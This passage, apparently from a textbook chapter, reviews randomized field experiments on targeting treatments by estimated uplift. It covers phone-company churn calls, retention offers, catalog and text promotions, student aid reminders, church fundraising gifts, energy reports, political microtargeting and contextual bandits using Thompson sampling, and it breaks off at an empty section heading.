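### Advice that drove customers away

A mobile operator in South America had many customers who would have saved money on a larger plan. They paid a fixed amount of about $37 a month, which came with a bonus, and then bought roughly $76 of additional credit without one. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, tested what happened when the company told these customers they could save by switching.

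The experiment covered 64,147 of these customers. The researchers randomly assigned 54,089 to receive a phone call recommending one of the two largest plans and the other 10,058 to a control group. Anyone who switched within a month got $15 of extra credit in each of the next three months. Managers hoped that customers on a suitable plan would be less likely to leave.

Over the following three months, 10.0% of the customers on the call list left, against 6.4% of the control group. The difference of 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3, is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The calls caused about 1,900 customers to leave. Average monthly revenue per customer also fell by $3.60 more than in the control group, almost entirely because of these departures, since customers who stayed spent as much as the controls who stayed.

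Only 828 customers, or 1.5% of those on the call list, accepted the offer. They left at a rate of 5.9%, slightly below the control group's 6.4%, and Ascarza and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could have used this comparison to declare the campaign a success. But customers chose whether to accept, and those already planning to leave had little reason to. The other 98.5% had also received the treatment, and 10.1% of them left.

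The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that many people stay with a phone company because they never think about switching, and a call about changing plans may start them thinking about changing companies too. In support of this, 8.2% of customers who rejected the offer later switched plans without the $15 credit, compared with 6.5% of the controls. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between people who accept and people who refuse. The second explanation is that the call reminded customers how much they had been overspending. The calls did more harm among customers with erratic or falling spending, who were already at higher risk of leaving.

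| Customers | Left, control group | Left, call group | Effect of the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady spending | 6.1% | 8.8% | +2.7 points |
| Erratic spending | 6.7% | 11.5% | +4.8 points |
| Rising spending | 6.6% | 9.0% | +2.4 points |
| Falling spending | 6.3% | 10.9% | +4.6 points |

The calls increased customer departures in every row. An uplift model could have helped the company find the customers whom the calls harmed least, but on these figures it would have been better to stop calling.

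### Risk of leaving against uplift

The South American operator chose people who would save money on a bigger plan. Companies more often rank customers by how likely they are to leave and make offers to those at the top. This is a response model for departures, and it has the same weakness as one for purchases. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 50% chance of leaving and an offer lowers it to 49%, while another 1,000 have a 15% chance and the offer lowers it to 9%. The offer prevents 10 departures in the high-risk group and 60 in the low-risk group.

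In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used data from two randomized experiments to compare the two ways of choosing customers. In one, a North American membership organization included a gift with some renewal messages. In the other, a Middle Eastern phone company texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts. She used random forests to estimate each customer's uplift, which here means the reduction in the chance of leaving.

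*Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* (American Marketing Association, 2023) reports that targeting by uplift reduced departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than targeting by risk. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave. These differences are large, but neither company in the study compared the two targeting rules directly. Ascarza simulated both rules on data from the companies' experiments (Grewal, 2019), so the advantage may not carry over to later campaigns.

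Uplift in retention doesn't account for how much each customer is worth. In *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, Lemmens and Gupta (2020) rank customers by the profit an offer would add after its cost. This is the profit rule from the shop example, with a different margin for each customer. Their method also penalizes prediction errors by how much money they would lose. In two field experiments, it produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models.

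### When calling likely leavers works

Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo found that calling high-risk customers can work, although Ascarza's results might suggest that companies should leave them alone. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* describes their experiment with a company that sells television, internet and phone service in one package to more than a million households. Each month for eight months, a model identified the households most likely to leave.

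The researchers also tested whether calling a household's friends would help. They identified friends from landline records, counting two households as connected if they had called each other repeatedly, including in the evening and on a weekend. They randomly assigned each likely leaver, together with its friends, to one of four conditions. When two likely leavers shared a friend, the researchers merged their networks and assigned both to the same condition to limit spillover between the groups.

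| Who was on the call list | Likely leavers | Left by January 2016 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3,996 | 15.5% to 17.8% |
| Friends only | 3,895 | 14.9% to 17.2% |
| Likely leaver only | 33,312 | 14.2% to 15.0% |
| Likely leaver and friends | 3,820 | 12.4% to 14.6% |

After adjusting for month and predicted risk, the researchers estimate that putting a household likely to leave on the list lowered its chance of leaving by 1.9 percentage points, from a baseline of 17.2%. Putting its friends on the list as well lowered the chance by another 1.3 points. Calls to the friends alone had no detectable effect. The value of calling one household depended on whether the company also called others. A model that scores customers one at a time cannot represent this dependence.

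The researchers projected each household's bills over ten years to estimate how the calls changed its value to the company. Calling only the likely leaver raised that household's projected value by 2.1%, and calling its friends too raised it by 6.4%. Averaged over the likely leaver and its friends, the gains per household were $36 (standard error $19) and $85 (standard error $26). The $36 gain could be close to zero, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the calls.

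These results and the South American ones can both be right, because the companies made different offers to customers in different positions. The South American customers had no contract and could leave at any time. The television and internet customers signed up for fixed terms, with a penalty for leaving early, and accepting an offer usually renewed the term. The calls added an average of about 71 days to the time left on the contracts of customers who were likely to leave. The calls may therefore have delayed some departures rather than prevented them, although the researchers counted departures up to a year after the last calls.

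The offers were also different. The call-center agents began with a satisfaction survey and made an offer only if they thought the household was likely to leave. Most offers were discounts of $3 or $7 a month, or a cheaper plan with fewer channels or slower internet. The South American callers asked people to commit to a larger monthly payment, even if it would save them money later. Prepaid customers will respond to a better offer. Godinho de Matos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on 961 prepaid phone customers whose accounts were a week from suspension. The two thirds randomly chosen to receive free calling credit used their phones more and left less often than the rest.

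Godinho de Matos and colleagues' result is also consistent with Ascarza's. They found that calling likely leavers was better than not calling them, while Ascarza found that choosing customers by uplift was better than choosing them by risk. A campaign aimed at high-risk customers can therefore prevent some departures but fewer than a better-chosen list would. Nobody tested an uplift model on the television and internet customers, so we don't know how much it would have added.

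### From one campaign to the next

A retailer pays for every catalog it mails, so it can save money by choosing whom to leave out. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Optimal Targeting Policy Evaluation* (Hitsch, Misra and Zhang, 2024), which introduced treatment effect projection, used records from a retailer that randomly chose which customers would get a catalog in 2015 and repeated the campaign a year later. Hitsch, Misra and Zhang trained their models on 2015 data with up to 128 facts about each customer. They then estimated profits on 2015 customers not used in training and on the 2016 campaign.

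In the published results, every targeting policy earned more than mailing everyone or mailing nobody. In both the 2015 and 2016 data, methods that estimate uplift directly, such as causal forests and treatment effect projection, typically earned more than those that subtract one prediction from another, such as the S- and T-learners. The exception was the transformed outcome method, which earned less than many of the subtraction methods because its labels are noisy.

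This is better evidence than a random split of one campaign, because a year passed between training and testing. But the conditions were favorable, since the same company repeated a similar mailing to the same kind of customers. The researchers also calculated the profits by off-policy evaluation, without mailing anyone according to the new policies.

In *Targeting Prospective Customers* (2020), Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis field-tested rules for choosing which promotion to send to people who were not yet customers. They used data from one large experiment to train seven machine-learning methods, each of which produced a rule. They then ran a second large experiment to compare the seven rules with each other and with treating everyone the same.

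With ideal training data, methods that fit a model of how customers' characteristics relate to their responses performed best. They did better than methods that look up the most similar past customers or sort people directly into classes. This advantage vanished when the training data had any of four common problems.

- **Covariate shift** means that the mix of people has changed, for example because the company is now mailing to a different region.
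- **Concept shift** means that similar people now respond differently, perhaps because of the season or a competitor's sale.
- **Aggregation** means that the data describe groups, such as everyone in a postal district, instead of individuals.
- **Imbalanced data** contain far more examples of some cases than of others.

The better methods lost their lead because they made more use of the information in the training data, so their performance fell more when that information got worse. A company that chooses a method using clean data from spring may therefore find by autumn that its choice makes no difference. The four problems are common when a company looks for new customers, because it knows little about them and its training data come from people it has already contacted.

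### 140 campaigns at one company

Most companies analyze each experiment separately. *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) combines experiments from a phone company in the Middle East that texts promotions to its prepaid customers. The data cover 584,141 customers and 140 campaigns over 96 weeks. A campaign might offer bonus credit for topping up or try to revive a dormant account.

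Each week the company chose which campaigns to run and used fixed rules to decide which customers qualified, such as not having topped up for seven days. It then randomly chose about 79% of those who qualified to get the text and kept the rest as controls. The average customer took part 28 times, getting about 22 texts and being in the control group about 6 times. The outcome was the amount the customer topped up over the next 30 days, compared with the 30 days before.

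Repetition makes it possible to estimate something that a single experiment cannot. If a customer regularly tops up more after weeks with a text than after weeks without one, she is probably more responsive than someone who doesn't, even if the company's records describe the two identically. Ebbes and colleagues call this unobserved heterogeneity. Like flicking a light switch on and off, the comparison assumes that some part of the customer stays the same from one week to the next. Their model splits the effect of a text into five parts:

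effect = overall average + campaign + week + what the records show about the customer + the customer's own hidden responsiveness.

The records include each customer's recent phone use and recent texts. The model also estimates a fixed number for each customer that the records don't show. This number is very uncertain because each person has so few control weeks, so the model pulls each estimate toward the average unless the data clearly support a different value.

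| Source of differences in the effect | Standard deviation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden responsiveness | 5.77 | 60.8% |
| Recorded phone use and past texts | 2.84 | 29.9% |
| Campaign | 0.54 | 5.7% |
| Week | 0.35 | 3.7% |

Hidden differences between customers account for nearly two thirds of the variation, and the choice of campaign matters little. These shares are calculated from standard deviations. The more usual method, which uses variances, would put the hidden share at about 80% if the four parts are unrelated. Ebbes and colleagues note that uncertainty in the individual estimates may inflate the hidden share.

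A test on data held back from training suggests that the model exaggerated the differences between customers. The slope relating predicted to actual effects was 0.12, with a range of 0.04 to 0.21. A slope of 1 would mean that the predicted differences were the right size on average, and a slope of 0 would mean that they had no relation to the actual ones. At 0.12, a predicted gap of $10 between two customers' effects corresponded to an actual gap of about $1.20 on average. Some of the shortfall may come from the test itself, if it used random draws from the model's range of plausible effects instead of its best estimates. The predictions are informative, but the company shouldn't take the size of any one customer's estimated effect literally.

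Pooling the experiments also helped the researchers judge individual campaigns. When they analyzed each campaign alone, about 2.5% had a significantly positive effect and 2.5% a significantly negative one, as one would expect by chance if no campaign had any effect. The combined model found clear effects for 17.1% of campaigns, with 10% positive and 7.1% negative. A promotion can lose money by giving free credit to people who would have paid. The effect was positive among customers who had barely used their phones in the previous month and clearly negative among the heaviest users.

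By contrast, *Estimating Marketing Component Effects* (Ellickson, Kar and Reeder, 2023) found that an online clothing retailer's least engaged customers responded least to its emails, based on 34 promotions sent to more than 1.3 million people. The data were not randomized, so the estimates relied on having the same customer records that the retailer used to choose recipients. The difference may still be real, because a dormant phone customer has no regular spending for a promotion to replace, whereas an email cannot influence a shopper who has stopped opening the retailer's messages.

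### Repeated contact wears out the response

Ebbes and colleagues also used the records to study fatigue. They gave each customer a running score for past texts, in which a text counts fully at first and loses a quarter of its remaining weight every week. A customer who got a text every week would approach a score of 4. Customers with higher scores responded less to the next text, and their responsiveness took more than eight weeks without a text to return to near its original level. The average gap since the last contact was about three and a half weeks, so most customers rarely had time to recover.

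This evidence is a little weaker than the evidence on the texts themselves. A coin toss decided whether a qualifying customer got each text, but the company's rules decided how often she qualified. People who qualified often may have differed from the rest in ways the model did not fully capture. The pattern still matters for uplift models because it means a customer's uplift depends on what the company has already done to her. A model trained on customers who had not been texted recently would overestimate their response after two months of weekly texts.

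### How much the phone company could gain

Ebbes and colleagues held back one randomly chosen record for each of about 462,000 customers to measure the value of targeting. They used off-policy evaluation to estimate average revenue over 30 days if the company texted only customers with a positive predicted effect.

| Policy | Share of customers texted | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Company's actual practice | 79.5% | $91.60 |
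| Random selection | 49.5% | $91.77 |
| Positive predicted effect | 49.5% | $92.61 |

The gain over the company's practice was 1.1%, or about $1 per customer each time. Texting a random half of customers earned as much as texting 80%, which implies that the average text added almost no revenue. The model's advantage came from choosing whom not to text. About 83% of the gain came from hidden responsiveness. This figure is more convincing than the 60.8% in the earlier table, because noise in the estimates can't raise revenue on data held back from training.

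Gains varied with the campaign's aim. They were 3.9% for campaigns to revive dormant accounts, 2.5% for campaigns to sell an additional service, and practically zero for "development" campaigns, the largest category, which mostly gave customers information.

The gain was largest, 10.8%, in the third of campaigns with the most balanced experiments, where about 75% of customers got the text. It was 2.1% in the middle third, where about 80% got it. In the least balanced third, where about 82% got it, the model did 2.6% worse than the company. Ebbes and colleagues conclude that companies should keep larger control groups, because a model can't learn what a text does to people who almost always get it.

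The advice is sound, but the gap in results looks too large for that explanation alone. Moving from 82% to 75% makes an experiment only about a quarter more informative. Estimated revenue from the model's policy was almost the same in the two groups of campaigns ($91.50 and $91.56), while the company's own revenue was $82.56 in one and $93.98 in the other. The campaigns may have differed, so another company shouldn't expect a 10% gain just by enlarging its control group.

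The estimates also leave out the cost of the rewards, which the researchers could not see, and any benefit from giving customers a rest. Ebbes and colleagues therefore consider them conservative.

### Targeting for long-term revenue

A 30-day outcome can mislead a company that cares about the next three years. A discount may raise sales this month by bringing forward next month's purchases, or keep a subscriber only until the price goes back up. Waiting three years for results is rarely practical, so researchers look for short-term signals that can stand in for the long-term outcome.

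A company can use a *surrogate index* to estimate an experiment's long-term effect before the long-term outcomes are known. It uses old records to learn how early behavior predicts later revenue, then uses that relationship to predict the long-term outcomes of people in the new experiment. Suppose past subscribers who were still reading the news after two months went on to pay $200, and those who had stopped went on to pay $80. In a two-month experiment, 60% of the subscribers who got a discount are still reading, against 50% of the controls. The estimated long-term gain is 0.10 × ($200 − $80) = $12 per subscriber, before subtracting the cost of the discount.

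The calculation assumes that the discount affects later revenue only through the early signals in the data, and that the old relationship between those signals and revenue still holds. If people keep reading for two months because of a discount but leave as soon as they have to pay full price, the $12 of revenue that the index attributes to the discount never comes in.

The Boston Globe tested the approach in two large experiments that offered discounts to digital subscribers. In the first, researchers trained one targeting policy on actual long-term results and another on the surrogate index. The two policies did not differ significantly in value, and the researchers could rule out a large loss from using the index. A policy trained on short-term proxies alone did worse. It made no significant difference whether the index used subscribers' reading, their early payments or both.

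In the second experiment, the newspaper used the learned policy but kept some random assignment so that the researchers could update the policy for later subscribers. Although the program aimed to keep subscribers from leaving, the policy gave nearly half of them no discount. About 23% got nothing, and 25% got only a thank-you email. Most of the rest got one of two $5.99 offers, lasting four or eight weeks. Each of the deeper discounts went to fewer than 1% of subscribers.

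Short-term signals can be useful even when a company already has the long-term results. Suppose a coupon raises spending by $1 in the first month and has no effect afterward, and each customer's monthly spending varies randomly with a standard deviation of $20. Over a year, the effect is still $1, but the standard deviation grows to $20 × √12, or about $69. Detecting the effect in the yearly totals therefore takes 12 times as many customers as in the first month's. Huang and Ascarza (2024), in *Doing More with Less*, propose using short-term signals to fix ineffective long-term targeting.

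This is consistent with the Boston Globe result. A short window leaves out later effects and a long one adds noise, so the better choice depends on how long a treatment's effect lasts. A company can learn how long it lasts only by following at least one experiment to the end.

### What the marketing experiments leave out

We see only the experiments that researchers wrote up and journals accepted. A campaign that backfires can get published if the result is surprising, as the South American phone calls show. A dull result, such as a tie between an uplift model and a company's existing response model, is probably harder to publish. If so, the published studies overstate how much the choice of model usually matters. Nobody knows by how much, because no public list covers the experiments that companies ran but did not publish. Hitsch and colleagues add that replications need editors and reviewers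 who won't dismiss them as "already known".

The companies also selected themselves. To take part, a company has to be large, keep good records, and be willing to leave some customers untreated and let outsiders examine its data. Phone and internet providers easily meet these conditions and supplied most of the retention evidence. Eva Ascarza is an author of much of it, and two of her datasets come from phone companies in the Middle East that text top-up offers to customers. Counting papers therefore overstates how independent the findings are.

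Companies that cooperate with researchers also set conditions. The television and internet provider wanted its call center to concentrate on likely leavers, so that group was more than eight times the size of any other. The catalog retailer's agreement with the researchers kept its profit margins and mailing costs secret, so readers can't work out what the gains were worth to the company. Readers also can't check the assurance its data science team gave the researchers that the 2015 assignment was completely random.

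All these studies measured what customers paid or whether they left, but not whether they were better off. A retained household may have been glad of the discount, or may have been tied to a contract it had meant to end. The South American operator's calls offered people a cheaper way to use their phones, and about 1,900 of them left as a result. They may have found a better deal elsewhere, but the researchers had no data on where they went.

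## Field experiments on nudges, giving and political persuasion

Colleges, charities, utilities and political campaigns also have to decide whom to contact, and researchers have applied the same models to their experiments. Many of the treatments are *nudges*, such as reminders. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave this name to changes that steer people's behavior without forbidding anything or altering their financial incentives much, so a discount doesn't count.

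### Reminders to students

American college students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and ideas42, an organization that applies behavioral science, tested reminders on more than 53,000 community college students who had not renewed by February. The control group got the college's usual emails. The other students got additional emails and a text every week or two from March to May. One message said that many people renew in 30 minutes or less. The reminders raised the share of students who filed by the June 30 deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

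Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, asked whom the university should remind if it could remind only half of the students. They trained a causal forest on the 2017 data and used off-policy evaluation to test it on students it had not seen. The reminders worked three to five points better in the half with the higher predicted effects. Students who had dropped out by the spring responded less, and there was no sign that the reminders discouraged anyone. The forest exaggerated the differences between students only moderately. The slope relating predicted to actual effects was between 0.63 and 0.79 in 2017, much closer to 1 than the 0.12 in the phone company's texting data.

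In the 2017 data, reminding the students least likely to file would have been worse than reminding students chosen at random. A college without experimental data might well choose those least likely to file, because they seem to need a reminder most.

| Who gets the reminders | Share of the total gain in filing |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% |
| A random half | 50% |
| The half least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
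| The half with the highest effects according to the causal forest | 68% (95% interval 60% to 77%) |
| The half chosen by a combined rule | About 75% (67% to 84%) |

Athey and colleagues think that a weak nudge works best on students who are already close to filing. Reminding the students most likely to file did better than targeting with the causal forest when the university reminded a large share of students. Nobody could have known beforehand whether it was better to remind the students most likely to file or those least likely to.

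The combined rule uses a prediction of who will file, but lets the experiment decide how that prediction relates to the effect. It assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α(x) + βW,

where p is a student's chance of filing, W is 1 for students who got reminders, and α(x) comes from a random forest that predicts filing without a reminder. The number β is the same for everybody, so a reminder multiplies each student's odds of filing by the same factor. If that factor is 1.5, a student with a 5% chance of filing goes up to 7.3%, one with a 50% chance goes up to 60%, and one with a 95% chance goes up to 96.6%. The rule therefore starts with students in the middle, and in this experiment it left those with the lowest chances until last.

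This rule probably beat the causal forest because it uses only one number about the treatment from the experiment, and past filing is easy to predict. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the size of its lead is uncertain. In simulations based on the same students, the forest did better only when the researchers made the effects differ between students two or three times as much as the forest had estimated.

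The best policy was still to remind everyone, because the messages cost very little and harmed nobody, and even the combined rule would have lost a quarter of the extra applications. Athey and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and add that targeting would matter more if the treatment were costly or if there were several treatments that suited different people.

### Helping the neediest or those who respond most

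The students who were least likely to renew their aid also benefited least from the reminders. A college that cares most about these students could give their applications more weight when it chooses whom to remind, or look for something that works better for them than a text.

Antipoverty programs also have to choose between reaching the poorest households and reaching those the aid would help most. Many use a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from facts that are easy to check. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, used data from a charity's cash transfers in Kenya to build tests that predict both how poor a household is and how much the money will help it.

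Suppose a transfer raises one household's spending from $1.00 to $1.30 a day and another's from $2.00 to $2.50. If every dollar counts the same, the second household should get the money, because it gains 50 cents and the first gains 30. If a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who has half as much, the first household's gain counts as 60 cents, so it should get the money instead. The decision depends on how much the program favors the poor and on how far apart the two gains are.

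In the Kenyan data, Haushofer and colleagues found that choosing households by poverty alone was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive". This doesn't mean a program should ignore poverty, since their tests took account of both poverty and impact. In the 2022 version of the paper, they also showed that a planner using simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion. But a simple model was the better choice for the student reminders, so neither simple nor complex models are safe to adopt without a check on held-out data.

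### Gifts to donors

A charity's problem is closer to a shop's, because a gift to a donor costs money and may not pay for itself. *Optimal Targeting in Fundraising* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with a Catholic Church fundraiser in a German city that writes to every church member once a year. In 2014, a random selection of the letters included a gift of three folded cards with flower pictures by Albrecht Dürer, with envelopes, which cost an extra €1.16 per letter. The experiment covered 2,354 previous donors and 17,425 people who had never donated.

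Among past donors, the gift raised the average donation by about €1.22, which roughly covered its cost. Targeting helps most in cases like this, where the average gain is close to the cost.

Most of the marketing studies estimate each person's uplift and then apply a cutoff. Cagala and colleagues searched for the targeting rule directly. They gave each person a doubly robust score, like the DR-learner's label, and subtracted the €1.16. They then searched every possible tree with two levels of questions for the one that selected the group with the highest total score. This search always finds the best combination of splits, which a causal tree can miss because it grows one split at a time.

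The resulting rule sent the gift to a third of past donors. Among people whose data were not used to choose the rule, it raised an estimated €17.61 per person after the cost of the gifts, 14.3% more than sending no gifts and 13.8% more than sending gifts to everyone. The gain over sending no gifts was €2.20 per person with a standard error of €0.81, so the true gain could be as low as 4% or as high as 25%. Across the 2,354 donors, the estimated gain is about €5,200. Donations over two years also rose, so the gifts did not just bring forward the next year's giving.

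Among people who had never donated, the gift raised the average donation by only 19 cents, and sending it to everyone would have lost 97 cents per person. The best targeting rule excluded nearly all of them and did no better than sending no gifts.

A single tree grown on all the past donors split them by how much they had given before and by the elevation of their homes. People on lower ground in this city live nearer the center, so elevation probably indicates what kind of neighborhood they live in. A rule that used only map data did about as well as one that used only donation records, while age, sex and marital status were of little use.

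There are two reasons for caution. In the revised version of the paper, Cagala and colleagues tried several other ways of estimating the rule. All raised less money from past donors, and only one significantly beat both sending gifts to everyone and sending none. They also repeated the experiment in 2015 with 3,616 different past donors and applied the 2014 rule to them. Among those who resembled the 2014 donors, the rule again beat sending no gifts, by €2.30 per person. In the full 2015 group, whose members had given larger sums and given more often, it beat sending none by only €0.45 and did €0.88 worse than sending gifts to everyone, and neither difference was significant. The change in donors between the two years is an example of covariate shift, one of the four problems that had eliminated the better methods' advantage in the field test on prospective customers.

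### Energy reports

Home energy reports are letters that compare a household's electricity use with that of similar neighbors and suggest ways to save. In *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, Knittel and Stolper (2025) analyzed 15 randomized waves of these reports, covering 902,581 customers of Eversource, the largest electric utility in New England. The reports cut electricity use by an average of 9 kilowatt-hours a month, or 1%. A causal forest predicted that the reduction would range from 1 to 33 kilowatt-hours a month across households.

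Knittel and Stolper valued each kilowatt-hour saved at 6.5 cents, which includes the environmental damage avoided, and put the cost of a year's reports at $7. On those figures a household has to save 9 kilowatt-hours a month to cover the cost of its letters, which is exactly the average saving. (They also counted an estimate of what each household would be willing to pay for the reports, which they borrowed from an earlier study.)

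They trained the forest on half of the households in their sample and used it to choose which of the other half should get reports. It picked 66,256 of 123,698 households, while the utility had sent reports to 102,853. The estimated benefit after costs rose by $2.21 per household per year, from $0.58 to $2.79. This is almost a fivefold increase because the program was close to breaking even to begin with. Part of the gain arises because the utility was running experiments and left some good candidates in the control group.

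A harder test applied a targeting rule based on the waves that began in 2014 to later waves, where households used less electricity and had larger homes. The benefit was still about three times that of the actual program. This is stronger evidence than the fundraising study provides, because the rule worked on households noticeably different from those it was based on.

However, a model with a single predictor, the household's past electricity use, came within 10% of the causal forest in both tests, and the difference was not significant. Past use is a useful predictor because heavy users have more to cut. More complex regressions did worse on the later waves, and the most complex one identified no households that were worth sending letters to.

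The households that saved most also had less valuable homes than those that saved least ($356,000 on average, against $460,000) and slightly lower incomes. Choosing households by response would not have favored richer ones here, though it might elsewhere.

### Political messages

Political microtargeting means using data about a voter to choose which message that voter sees. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested it with existing advertisements about policy issues. They measured how much each advertisement changed the opinions of different kinds of survey respondents, then used machine learning to choose which one to show to whom. They compared this strategy with showing everyone the advertisement that worked best on average.

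When all the advertisements argued for the same policy, targeting was about 70% more persuasive. The advantage came mostly from one of the two policies tested, and it was smaller in a second experiment, where the model chose which issue to raise with each person. Targeting on one trait, such as party affiliation, was enough, and adding others, such as age and moral values, brought no further gain. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". He was referring to elaborate targeting on several traits, not the much older practice of showing Democrats and Republicans different advertisements.

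Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, call the benefit of matching advertisements to people's personalities "well-established", and found that pop-up warnings did not remove it. But they compared matched advertisements with unmatched ones. A matched advertisement can beat an unmatched one without beating the best single advertisement, and a campaign needs the second comparison to decide whether to collect the data. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found no clear advantage of tailored AI-written messages over a generic one.

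Campaigns already do much of the necessary testing. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analyze 146 advertising experiments run by campaigns in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Respondents in these survey experiments usually see one advertisement and answer questions right afterward, so the effects may be larger than among people scrolling past it at home.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) measured how social media advertising affected turnout in the 2020 US presidential election. Acronym, a left-leaning organization, spent $8.9 million over eight months of 2020 on advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It withheld them from a random control group of 287,735 voters, while the 1.7 million people in the treatment group saw an average of 754 advertisements each. The researchers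 then checked public records to see who had voted.

The campaign's average effect on turnout was effectively zero (−0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12). This average may combine two opposite effects. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a model scored as leaning toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning toward Trump, which would be roughly 1,800 more voters in the first group and 1,300 fewer in the second. Both changes count as gains for Acronym, although the second consists of people not voting.

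The evidence for this split is limited. The 0.7-point gap has a p-value of 0.036, and the researchers found no significant effects when they divided people by age, gender, race or Trump's 2016 margin in their state. The gap was clearer in early voting, at 1.0 points with a standard error of 0.3, but the researchers had not planned that analysis and call it exploratory. They had planned to compare people by registered party, but they lacked registration data for 72% of people, so they also used the Trump score. The campaign aimed to change votes, but the researchers could not see how anyone voted.

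### How the gains compare with marketing

The energy reports and the political messages had the largest percentage gains, but those gains are measured against the effect of the same treatment without targeting. The gains in donations, revenue and vaccination rates are measured against the total, including what people would have done anyway. Among these, smaller studies tended to find larger gains. Targeting raised donations by 14% among 2,354 donors, but raised revenue by only 1.1% among 462,000 phone customers. It raised flu vaccination rates by 18% in the smaller of two experiments and by 4% in the larger. Donors may differ from one another more than phone customers do, but small studies also have noisy results, and researchers are more likely to write up the ones that happen to be large. A charity planning a budget should therefore expect less than 14%.

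In several of these settings, targeting on one fact about a person captured most of the benefit, whether that was past electricity use, the predicted chance of filing, or a single political trait. Similarly, in the Criteo data, a simple forecast of who would visit matched the causal forest by Qini. But the people who responded most differed from case to case. The energy reports worked best on the heaviest users, the student reminders on students with a middling chance of filing, and the phone company's promotions on customers who had almost stopped using their phones. An organization can use a simple model, but it needs an experiment to find out which people to target.

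Marketing has better evidence that the gains from targeting hold up in practice. The university, the church and the utility did not use the new rules to contact people, so their gains are all estimates from earlier experiments. Tappin and colleagues showed people the messages their model chose, but in a survey. The Boston Globe used its learned policy on real subscribers, and the study of prospective customers tested its rules in a second experiment.

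## Deployed systems that experiment continuously

The Boston Globe kept some random assignment when it deployed its targeting policy so that it could update the policy with data from later subscribers. Other companies and health researchers have automated this cycle. Their software chooses a treatment for each person, records the outcome, revises its estimates and chooses again for as long as the program runs.

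### How a contextual bandit works

The usual algorithm for this is a *contextual bandit*. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between trying each machine and playing the one that has paid best so far. "Contextual" means the algorithm also has data about the person it is dealing with.

A common version is Thompson sampling, which goes through four steps for each person.

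1. The algorithm starts with a belief about how well each treatment works for someone with this person's characteristics. The belief is a range of plausible values, some likelier than others, and it is wide when there is little data.
2. It draws one value at random from each treatment's range.
3. It gives the person the treatment with the highest draw.
4. It observes the result and updates its belief about that treatment.

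Suppose a shop writes to ten new customers a week and has two offers, free shipping (A) and $5 off (B). With no data yet, it considers every purchase rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible for both. Once s of the customers who received an offer have bought and f have not, the plausibility of a purchase rate p for that offer is proportional to p^s (1 − p)^f.

| Week | Chance that B gets the higher draw | Bought with A | Bought with B | Total for A | Total for B |
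|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 73% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 48% | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 13 | 5 of 17 |
| 4 | 79% | | | | |

In the first week each offer is equally likely to get the higher draw, so each goes to about five of the ten customers. B sells slightly better, so in the second week it goes to seven of the ten, but only one of those seven buys. Both offers have now sold to a quarter of the people who received them. A's estimate is very slightly higher than B's, because A has less data and the starting assumption still pulls its estimate up more. The third week's results favor B again, and in the fourth week about eight customers in ten will get it.

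An algorithm that always sent the offer with the better record would have sent B to everyone in the second week because of one extra sale. Thompson sampling keeps trying the offer that looks worse, but less often as the evidence builds up.

The example has only one kind of customer. Keeping separate counts for many kinds is impractical, so real systems use a regression or a neural network, and the algorithm maintains a probability distribution over the model's coefficients. To estimate uplift, the algorithm also needs "no offer" as one of its options.

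### What it costs to learn and earn at the same time

A bandit gives fewer people the worse treatment than an experiment with equal groups, but it measures the difference between the treatments less precisely. If 90% of the next 1,000 customers get B and 10% get A, the estimated difference has about 2.8 times the variance it would have with 500 in each group. A company may want to know how much better B was, perhaps to decide whether the $5 is worth paying, and with a bandit it has to wait longer to find out.

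The simple averages are also biased, because the algorithm uses early results, which are partly luck, to decide how much more to test each option. Suppose an offer sells to half of the people who get it. The shop tries it on one customer, drops it if she doesn't buy, and otherwise tries it on one more. The shop records a purchase rate of 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, so the average recorded rate is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. The average is too low because the shop stops testing after a bad start, when more trials could raise the recorded rate, but continues after a good start, when more trials could lower it.

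Changes over time cause a different error. Suppose offers A and B work equally well, and each sells to 2% of the people who receive it in November and 6% in December. By chance, the algorithm sends each offer to 500 people in November, then sends A to 100 and B to 900 in December. Over the two months, A has sold to 2.7% of its recipients and B to 4.6%, only because a larger share of B's offers went out in December.

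Analysts can correct for this by comparing the offers within each month. More generally, they can use the weights from off-policy evaluation if the software records each offer's probability and keeps it above some minimum. The minimum loses the shop some sales, since it keeps sending an offer that it believes is worse.

### Prompts on phones

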